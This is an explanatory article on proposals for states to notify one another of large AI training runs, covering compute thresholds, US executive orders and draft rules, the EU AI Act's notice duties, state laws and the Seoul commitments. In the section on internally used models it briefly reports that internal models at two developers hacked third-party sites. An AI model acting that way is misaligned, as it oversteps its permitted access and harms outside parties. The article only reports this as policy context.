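# International notification of large AI training runs among states of unequal capability

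## Training runs, notification and unequal states

International notification of large AI training runs is a proposed arrangement in which states would tell one another, or a common body, when a company or agency on their territory trains a very large AI model. A training run is the computation, usually lasting weeks or months, that produces such a model from data. Proposals differ on when states should give notice, who should receive it, and whether other states may object. No treaty in force in December 2026 requires such notification.

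The case for notification rests on the harm that very capable models could do. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues list cyberattacks and the development of chemical and biological weapons among the possible misuses, and add that more capable models may have dangerous abilities not seen in earlier ones. A government that knows a rival is about to train such a model can ask questions or prepare. For similar reasons, states already warn each other of missile launches, nuclear accidents and hazardous projects near a border. With AI, as with missiles, only a few states have much to notify, and any of them may decline to join.

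### Measuring a run

During training, chips repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a model to make its outputs fit the data better. The usual measure of a run's size is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled. In this comparison, a chip's performance, measured in FLOP per second, is the car's speed.

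The largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, would need about 1,600 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at the rated speed in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on computing sites, so developers run very large numbers of chips in parallel. The computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are growing about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

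A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, and American rules have used 10²⁶. Pistillo and colleagues give several reasons for regulating training compute. It tracks performance, though with occasional surprising leaps, and no model can be trained without it. It is also a number that developers can estimate before training and others can check afterwards. The advance estimate matters most for notices between states, because developers have to plan the computation and secure the chips before training, while a dangerous ability can be observed only once the model exists.

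Cost keeps the number of notifiable runs small. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of a 10²³ FLOP run at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data to show that the most expensive runs now cost hundreds of millions. The largest sites also take about two years to build. A university department can't cross a threshold at this level by accident.

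A treaty's compute threshold determines which states have training runs to notify. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a count from about mid-2025, listed 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, from developers in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. Of the models with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 were above 10²⁶ FLOP, and both are American. On those figures, raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would have reduced the number of notifying states from four to one.

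Outsiders can only approximate these numbers. When developers disclosed too little, Epoch often inferred the computation from a model's test scores, and these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of the training data or the duration of training for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Even a notice with only a developer's name, a date and a FLOP figure would give other governments information they otherwise have to guess.

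### Where the measure fails

A threshold measures computation, but governments worry about capability, and the relation between the two keeps changing. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year as algorithms and data improve, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At Ho's central rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a year and 10²⁴ in two. A tenfold fall would take more than three years at the slow end of Ho's range and about seven months at the fast end.

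Ho acknowledges that the evidence is poor, and some algorithmic gains grow with the size of the run. In one comparison, a modern network design needed 6.3 times less computation than an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds for far larger runs, progress in algorithms helps the owners of big clusters more than those trying to keep their runs small, and thresholds may become outdated more slowly than the headline rate implies. The computation needed for a given capability is still falling, however. *The Closing Window* explains that governments would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold, and that dangerous training would eventually fit on small clusters that no one monitors.

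Developers can also build on existing models. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Ho cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities using 3% of the computation needed to train the larger model. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for a particular purpose, typically needs less than 1% of the computation of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If it could get access to someone else's model, a state with no large cluster could therefore obtain a capable model of its own without hosting a notifiable run.

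Developers first train a model on a large amount of data (pre-training) and then refine it, for instance by rewarding good answers (post-training). Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A notification rule has to state whether its threshold covers pre-training alone or the sum of all stages.

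Even the full sum leaves out the computation used to run the finished model. A model can do better by reasoning for longer, or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it spends more computation on each answer. The second training run is a hundred times smaller by the measure a threshold uses.

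Both Ansari and Pistillo et al. still treat thresholds as a useful filter that picks out models for closer attention. Notification suits that modest role better than a licence or a ban would, since a needless notice about a harmless model is a small burden. Failing to give notice of a dangerous model is a more serious error, and the absence of a notice is not reliable evidence of what a state's smaller models can do.

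### Forms of notice and their recipients

Thresholds can trigger lighter or heavier duties. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) describes proposals in which developers above a threshold must report their training, accept monitoring or, potentially, stop. Duties between states vary in the same way, and treaties on other subjects include examples of each.

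| Form | What the notifying state does | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Notice after a run | Reports a run that has ended | Under the Registration Convention of 1975, states send the United Nations details of objects they have launched into space |
| Notice before a run | Announces a run in advance, then proceeds | Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union undertook to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead |
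| Notice with consultation | Announces a run and discusses it, but keeps the decision | Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a state consults its neighbours about projects likely to harm their environment |
| Notice with approval | Waits for consent before the run starts | Under the Basel Convention of 1989, a state may not let hazardous waste leave until the importing state consents in writing |
| Incident notification | Warns that an AI system has caused or threatens serious harm | Under a 1986 convention, states report nuclear accidents whose effects may cross a border |

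Advance notice is more useful to the recipient than a report afterwards because other governments can use the time while the model trains. Leading models have trained for more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI. Advance notice is also less exact, since a developer may abandon a run halfway or train well past the first estimate, so a serious rule would require a corrected report at the end. A leading state has most reason to refuse a requirement for approval, which would give rivals a veto over an industry in which it is ahead. An event triggers incident notification, so a state might have to report an incident involving a model whose training run was too small to announce.

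Who receives a notification matters as much as when it is sent. The first recipient is usually the developer's home government, which can only pass on what it knows, so an international reporting duty naturally builds on a domestic one. That government might then tell a single rival in confidence, which suits two states that mainly fear each other but leaves all others uninformed. It might instead tell a common body, such as an international secretariat, which could withhold commercial details and circulate only a summary. Publication would inform every state at once, including those outside the agreement, but also every competitor. Developers that now keep training details secret would presumably resist publication most.

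States must first decide which of them should send the notice. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that most frontier developers rent the chips they train on, and that American technology companies often build data centres abroad. Chinese companies can also rent computing power overseas. Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model in Malaysia on machines owned by a company from a third country. All three governments have a claim to know about the run, and each could plausibly leave the notice to the others. A regime has to assign the duty by where the computation takes place or by the developer's nationality, or else accept some double reporting.

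### Tiers and asymmetries

Members of a notification regime can have different obligations. States in the binding tier have a legal duty to notify, and one that conceals a run breaks international law. States in the voluntary tier notify because they have made a political promise or because they choose to. Their notices may contain the same information, but a state that stops sending them breaks at most a promise. A state that has not joined the agreement, called a non-party, has no obligations under it.

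A tiered design can attract a state that would refuse a treaty. But if states without large clusters accept the binding duty and states with them choose the voluntary tier, the law will cover almost no runs, and notification of the runs that matter will depend on goodwill.

Two kinds of inequality create this risk, and they call for different remedies. The first, capability asymmetry, exists when members of a regime differ greatly in their ability to train large models. Even if a rule binds all members equally, a few states then supply the information and the rest receive it. The suppliers may well want something in return. The second, the participation gap, exists when a state capable of large runs stays outside the regime. Members then lack information about that state's runs, and may fear that they are exposing their own plans to a state that reveals nothing.

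A notification pact can have members of similar capability without covering many of the largest training runs, and it can cover most of those runs even if its members are unequal. A pact among Canada, France and the United Kingdom would join states of roughly comparable capability but leave out nearly all the largest runs. A pact between the United States and China would cover most of them, although the two countries differ greatly in computing power.

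### Where the developers and clusters are in 2026

The gap between states depends on what one counts, and it is narrowest for notable models. In 2025 the United States produced 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each, according to Stanford HAI. However, "notable" also covers models of historical interest or with many citations, and fewer states are at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta as the best-resourced developers, and all five are American. When Poleg added up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch's database by country, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. These two are the frontier states of 2026, meaning those whose companies or agencies can carry out the largest runs.

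The gap between them is much wider in hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving some 18% for everyone else. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's *Data Centers* are all American. Epoch measures their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it.

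| Site | Country | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | United States | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | United States | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | United States | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | United States | 769,000 |
| Huawei Horinger (for comparison) | China | 81,000 |

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about one-eighteenth of the capacity of Colossus 2, though in *Huawei Horinger* Epoch AI expects another building to raise the site's total to 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December. The ranking includes only known sites. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, most of it in the United States, so a larger Chinese cluster could be missing. Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty, as Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illicitly by the end of 2025, roughly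 a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), counts 32 countries with data centres fit for advanced AI work and more than 150 with none. A duty to notify large runs would therefore place no burden on most potential members at present, and their signatures would add no information.

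Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that when fewer places hold the chips, fewer governments have to take part for monitoring to work. This simplifies the diplomacy, but it also makes each of those governments very hard to replace. A regime would lack one of the two frontier states if China stayed out, and the five leading developers and all of the largest known clusters if the United States did.

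Any notification regime raises three questions. The first is which of the five forms the United States and China would accept, given how far apart they are and how much a notice reveals. The second is whether binding and voluntary tiers can coexist, or whether the easier tier would draw states away from the stricter one. The third is how to enforce the regime and keep it credible when members are unequal or some states have not joined. A notice is of little use unless others can verify that it is true and that no state is conducting an undeclared run above the threshold.

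## Existing duties to report a training run: the United States and the European Union

The United States and the European Union have both required companies to report large training runs to a public authority. The American duty began in 2023 and ended in January 2025, and a voluntary arrangement for models close to release followed it. The European duty is in force and applies to any developer that supplies its models to the European market, wherever it is based. Neither set of rules requires a government to inform another government, so each is at most the domestic half of an international regime.

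### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Pistillo and colleagues describe it as the first real example of a compute threshold. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models or showed an intent to do so (Federal Register, 2023). These companies had to describe their "ongoing or planned" training and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

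The order set thresholds that would apply until Commerce wrote its own. A general model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, presumably because even a fairly small one might help someone design a pathogen. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the location and total computing power of each cluster. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

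At that speed, a cluster would complete 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real runs reach only part of a chip's rated speed, so a month is more realistic. The cluster threshold corresponds to about 50,000 H100 chips at their rated speed. Huawei's Horinger site would exceed it, and Colossus 2 would exceed it by a factor of almost thirty. Reports on clusters also help an authority check reports on runs, because a site of this size stays in place and an official who knows about it can ask what it has been used for.

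The duty covered planned training, but the temporary wording of the threshold described a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company could have argued that it did not have to report a run it had only planned.

### The 2024 draft rule on quarterly notices

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as likely developers. In September it proposed regular reporting. Under the draft rule in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have to email the Bureau every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. The same requirement would apply to large computing clusters. The Bureau would then send questions about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests, and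 the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

The draft required companies to give notice before a planned run. It let the Bureau ask questions but gave it no power to delay the training. The fixed reporting dates left a gap. A notice due on 15 April had to list everything planned up to 15 October, but a company that decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 May would not have to report it until 15 July, after 75 days of training. The longest runs would still be under way by then, but a shorter one could have finished.

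The draft also settled several questions that any treaty would have to address. It covered companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. An American company training a model in Malaysia would therefore have had to report, as would a foreign company training one in Texas. "Training" included pre-training and later stages such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The draft specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, because without such a convention two honest companies could report figures that differ by a factor of two for the same amount of computation.

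The reporting burden was small. The Bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if all 15 reported.

Confidentiality would have been the main obstacle to using these reports abroad. The Defense Production Act forbids disclosure of such information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. Commerce could not have forwarded a developer's notice to Beijing or to an international secretariat unless the president had made that determination or Congress had changed the law.

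### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model with potential for cyberattacks, and to name the customer. The provisional threshold was 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to supply the same information or lose the right to resell.

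Commerce published its proposal in January 2024, and BIS took comments until 29 April. The proposal would have required a provider to report any deal that it knew "could result" in such training. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that knowledge included awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer if a provider deliberately avoided finding out.

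The cloud proposal came closer to international notification than anything else in American rules, but only the US government would have received the information. It would have learned about foreign companies' training runs without help from their governments, because American firms own so many of the machines those companies rent. A state without large cloud companies can't do the same. The US government would still have learned nothing this way about a Chinese developer using a Chinese cluster.

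### Revocation

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump rescinded Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Commerce had not finalized either proposal. The order had lasted less than 15 months, and because Congress had never enacted the reporting duty, the president could end it without Congress.

This history may matter more to other governments than the thresholds do. A US promise to pass on notices from its developers would be worth little if the next president could remove the domestic duty to submit them. A statute would be harder to undo, so a foreign negotiator would have good reason to ask for one.

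### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) contains no compute threshold and no duty to report training. It directs the National Security Agency and other agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. A model that scores above a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask the government whether a model still under development belongs in this category, which is the closest the order comes to a notice about training. They may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

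Capability tests can catch an efficient small model that a compute threshold would miss. But they need a finished or nearly finished model, so a rival government that hoped for months of warning would get weeks at best, and only if the US government chose to tell it.

Coverage among the leading American companies is nevertheless good. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated earlier agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then the center had completed more than 40 assessments. Just Security objects that a voluntary regime covers only developers who are willing to cooperate.

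The framework that puts the June order into practice is secret. The administration finalised it in August, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish it, and *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor) reports a fear in the industry that firms outside that group will not volunteer for a review they know so little about. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The government released 132 pages of records in September, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). It later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy, *Trump Administration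 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reports.

Keeping test results secret is easy to justify, but because the rules are also secret, other states can't tell what an American developer must show or when, which makes the framework useless to them as a signal. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a compute or capability criterion, so that developers would at least know whether they are under review. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, cooperating with Washington could limit what developers may show a foreign regulator or a treaty body.

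It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, calls it a de facto licensing system, noting that the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and had OpenAI agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, used almost the same phrase to Semafor. Companies may volunteer more readily when they have seen what the government can do to those that don't. Some have since made promises about audits and internal controls under the White House Accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

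Chinese developers face no such pressure. On 4 August officials told American companies that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, would not undergo government testing, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The framework relies on cooperation with developers, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who thinks it was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. The lobbyist has a point, since a Chinese laboratory has little reason to hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. But the United States, which has the most leading developers, therefore reviews its own models and not those of its only close rival. The Center for American Progress concludes that Chinese models now face far fewer restrictions in the United States than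 American ones do.

### State laws

Three American states have passed laws on large developers, which a president can't rescind by executive order. California passed the first. Its legislature had earlier approved SB 1047, a 2024 bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a minimum training cost of $100 million, but the governor vetoed it, as Pistillo and colleagues recount.

The successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or have begun training one and intend to use that many. The count includes later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and issue a report when they release a new model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.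 All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. A developer can come under the law before its training run ends, but it need not tell anyone that the run has started.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to register with the state and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state will learn from registration who the developers are, but not their training schedules. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and requires independent audits from January 2028. An auditor may well learn of a large run while checking a company's safety practices, but none of the three laws requires a developer to announce one.

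### How notice works under the EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, those that can perform a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 51 defines a class of these models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change this threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. This is quicker than amending the Act, which matters because technical progress keeps making the threshold outdated.

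Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The provider is roughly the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies notification before the condition is met on the grounds that developers can tell from their plans, before training ends, that a model will meet it.

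Suppose a developer approves a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 1 March, to start on 1 April and last 100 days at a steady rate. Because the developer knows on 1 March that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, notice is due by 15 March, more than two weeks before training starts. If only the actual crossing counted, notice would be due on about 18 May, two weeks after the model passes 10²⁵ FLOP a third of the way through the run. If the developer instead planned to stop at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and decided on 1 June to continue to 1.2 × 10²⁵, notice would be due by 15 June.

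Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which take the same approach, providers should estimate their total training compute before the main pre-training run begins. The Act can therefore produce earlier notice than the American draft rule, whose quarterly reporting dates could leave a hastily planned run unreported for months. But the Act requires less information. The provider has to show that the model meets the condition, which it can do with a FLOP estimate, and does not have to report clusters as it would under the American rule.

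Recital 112 adds that early notice is especially important for models that a provider plans to release openly. Once anyone can download a model, the provider and the Commission have much less control over it.

#### Contesting the classification, and designation by the Commission

A European notice has heavier consequences than an American one would have had. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A provider can dispute the classification by arguing in its notice that the model is an exception and, because of its particular characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the model keeps its classification if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient.

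The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has reported to it, including one below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to such a model. The criteria for designation include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. This power partly addresses the problem of efficient small models, though the Commission must first learn of the model. A provider can ask for a new assessment no earlier than six months after designation.

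The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Other governments can see from the list which models are in this class, but it need not include when a developer plans to train the next one.

#### Representatives, foreign regulators and fines

Most of the companies concerned are based outside the EU. Article 54 of the AI Act requires these providers to appoint a representative in the EU, by written mandate, before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative must keep the technical documents for ten years and supply them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models are exempt from Article 54 unless the model poses systemic risk.

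Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to keep what they learn confidential. As an exception, the Commission and the member states may, where necessary, exchange confidential information with regulators in countries with which they have confidentiality arrangements. The EU could use this exception to pass on a notice about an American model to, say, the United Kingdom or Japan. It has no duty to do so, and the country where the run takes place has no right to be told.

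Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €3 billion. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which may be a greater threat than a fine to a company with many European customers.

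The power to fine providers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. Four months is too short for a contested case to finish, so the deterrent is still largely untested. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, dealt mainly with delays for high-risk AI systems and left the 10²⁵ FLOP presumption and the two-week deadline unchanged.

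### Market access as leverage

The EU's AI Act is the clearest existing case of a less capable jurisdiction requiring notice from developers in more capable ones. Of the four countries whose developers had models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP in Epoch AI's mid-2025 count, only France is in the EU. Most of the notices that the Act requires must therefore come from American and Chinese companies. The EU did not need the consent of the US or Chinese governments, because it attached the duty to access to its own market of about 450 million people, which it controls.

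The method suits notification particularly well because giving notice takes so little effort. A developer that has already planned a run knows the FLOP estimate, and sending it to Brussels is a small burden compared with losing European customers. The leverage would be weaker for a demand to halt training, because the company might lose more by complying than by leaving the EU market. A developer that stays out of that market altogether has no duty to notify the Commission. Meta's behaviour illustrates both staying in the market and withholding models from it. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but it remained subject to the Act. A year earlier it had kept its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

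The Act is harder to enforce against Chinese developers of open-weight models. It covers a model that a company supplies free of charge in the course of its business, so a Chinese developer that releases weights to Europeans must notify the Commission if the training passed 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act therefore covers the models that the American framework leaves out, but a start-up with few European customers and no European assets can ignore a fine, and the Commission can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. European companies that host the model or build products on it are easier to reach, but they can't report a training run on the developer's behalf months before it starts.

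Other states would also find it hard to copy the European Union's use of market access. A country with a small market can't credibly threaten to exclude a leading developer, and its companies might suffer more from the exclusion than the developer would. The method also creates no reciprocity between governments. The United States and China learn nothing about each other's runs from the Act, and either could come to see it as a way for Europe to collect information on an industry that it lacks. A state that has the developers also has leverage of its own. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

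### A model that its developer keeps for internal use

A developer could train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, thirty times the European threshold, and never release it, using it only to write code and help with research inside the company. Such models can still do harm outside the company. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked third-party sites.

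The AI Act applies to providers, the companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are. It excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. The most natural reading is that Article 52 does not apply to a developer that neither supplies its model to Europeans nor plans to, however large the run. The location of the chips makes no difference, so a run in France for purely internal use would fall outside the duty, as would one in Texas.

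Recital 97 complicates this answer. It exempts a company's own model from the Act's obligations if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An internal model that supports a service sold in Europe could therefore count as being on the market. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which could be read as bringing even purely internal models under the Act if they are large enough. But a recital helps to interpret the articles and can't create a duty that they lack, and the articles tie the duty to the market. The Commission might win this argument where a model supports European services, but it would have a much weaker case against a company that uses the model only for its own research.

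The duty to notify also depends on the developer's intentions. A developer that plans a European release has to give notice before training ends, even if it later cancels the release. One that plans to keep the model internal doesn't have to give notice unless it changes its mind. Outsiders can't tell which plan a developer has while the run is under way, and a developer can avoid early notice by leaving the decision open.

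| Rule | American developer | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 and the proposed rules of 2024 (never final; order revoked) | Yes, the draft rule required notice of planned and current runs | Only for a run in the United States or on an American company's cloud |
| Order 14409 (in force) | No, access is voluntary and precedes release | No |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | No notice of the run, but a large developer must send summaries of risks from internal use | Unlikely to apply in practice |
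| EU AI Act (in force) | Probably not, unless the model supports a product or service in the EU | The same |

Order 14110, which is no longer in force, was the only rule that clearly required developers to report training a model for internal use, because its duty applied to training itself. California may learn from a large developer's risk summary that the developer has a powerful internal model, but the summary need not give the size or date of the training run. For a Chinese developer, the only other possible duty is under Chinese law, and China's filing rules concern services offered to the public. A treaty that copied the European trigger would miss any model that a company or government trained for its own use.

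## Voluntary disclosure among many states: from the Seoul commitments to the Manchester Compact

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 cover the internal models that the AI Act probably misses. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to manage the risks of developing frontier models as well as releasing them, so the commitments apply whether or not a company plans to sell the model. But they have no legal force, and each company decides for itself what many of them require.

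### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, announced the commitments on 21 May. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Nine are based in the United States, two each in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each in Canada, France and China. Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined later.

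A company could join the Seoul commitments even if its government stayed out of the summit's other agreements. The leaders of ten states and the European Union agreed a separate declaration on AI safety, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China did not sign it, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes, although the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI made the company commitments.

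In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, the companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised to be open with the public, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share the details they withhold, as appropriate, with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters.

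None of this obliges a company to announce a run. A company could assess a planned model in January, start training in February and tell nobody, and still keep its commitments if it judged that sharing was not appropriate. The definition of a home government also excludes most states from the confidential details. The United States is home to nine of the original sixteen companies. Britain, which helped to organise the commitments, is home to none, unless Google DeepMind in London counts separately from Google. There is no public record of a company using the commitments to announce a run in advance, though one may have told its home government in confidence.

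### What a company could disclose before training

In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2025) sets out what these promises could mean in practice. Belfield lists eight items that a company could disclose before a frontier run and weighs publishing each one against disclosing it only to trusted recipients such as the home government, often without choosing between them. The paper does not discuss rival states, but the same worries about theft and competition apply to them with more force.

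| Item | Public | Home government | Rival state (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Roughly: schools and job centres could prepare, but competitors could time their own releases | Yes: cyber agencies can help protect the run, and evaluators can plan their work | Roughly: a month or quarter is enough to prevent surprise |
| Expected FLOP | As a range: an exact figure reveals costs | Yes: it shows whether the run crosses a compute threshold | As a range, for the same reason as the public |
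| Training data | In outline: companies treat their data as a trade secret | Yes: biological sequences, for instance, may point to dangerous abilities | Only whether the data include biological sequences |
| Expected capability | In general terms: details help competitors | Yes: it can prepare for new risks | Only whether the model may cross an agreed danger level |
| Monitoring during training | In outline: it reassures people, but details could expose weak points | Yes: it can judge whether the company would notice a surprise | In outline, including what would make the company stop |
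| Cluster location, owner, power source and size | Largely: satellites can see the biggest sites anyway | Yes: it can check that no run is happening without its knowledge | Site and size, but not which run is where, which would help a spy or saboteur |
| Security measures | Only a statement that they are sufficient | Yes: it can help to fix weaknesses | No: details would help a thief |
| Evaluators, with their time and resources | Yes: companies usually name them after training | Yes: official testers can prepare | Yes: outside testing is reassuring and the names reveal little |

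The home government can receive everything because it has a duty to protect the company and can punish officials who leak. A rival government has neither reason to be careful and may well pass a notice on to its own developers. A competitor that knows when a run will end can guess when the product will appear. While American companies are ahead, they have more to lose from such a leak than Chinese ones do. A first notice between the two countries would therefore probably contain little more than rough dates, a FLOP range and the names of the evaluators.

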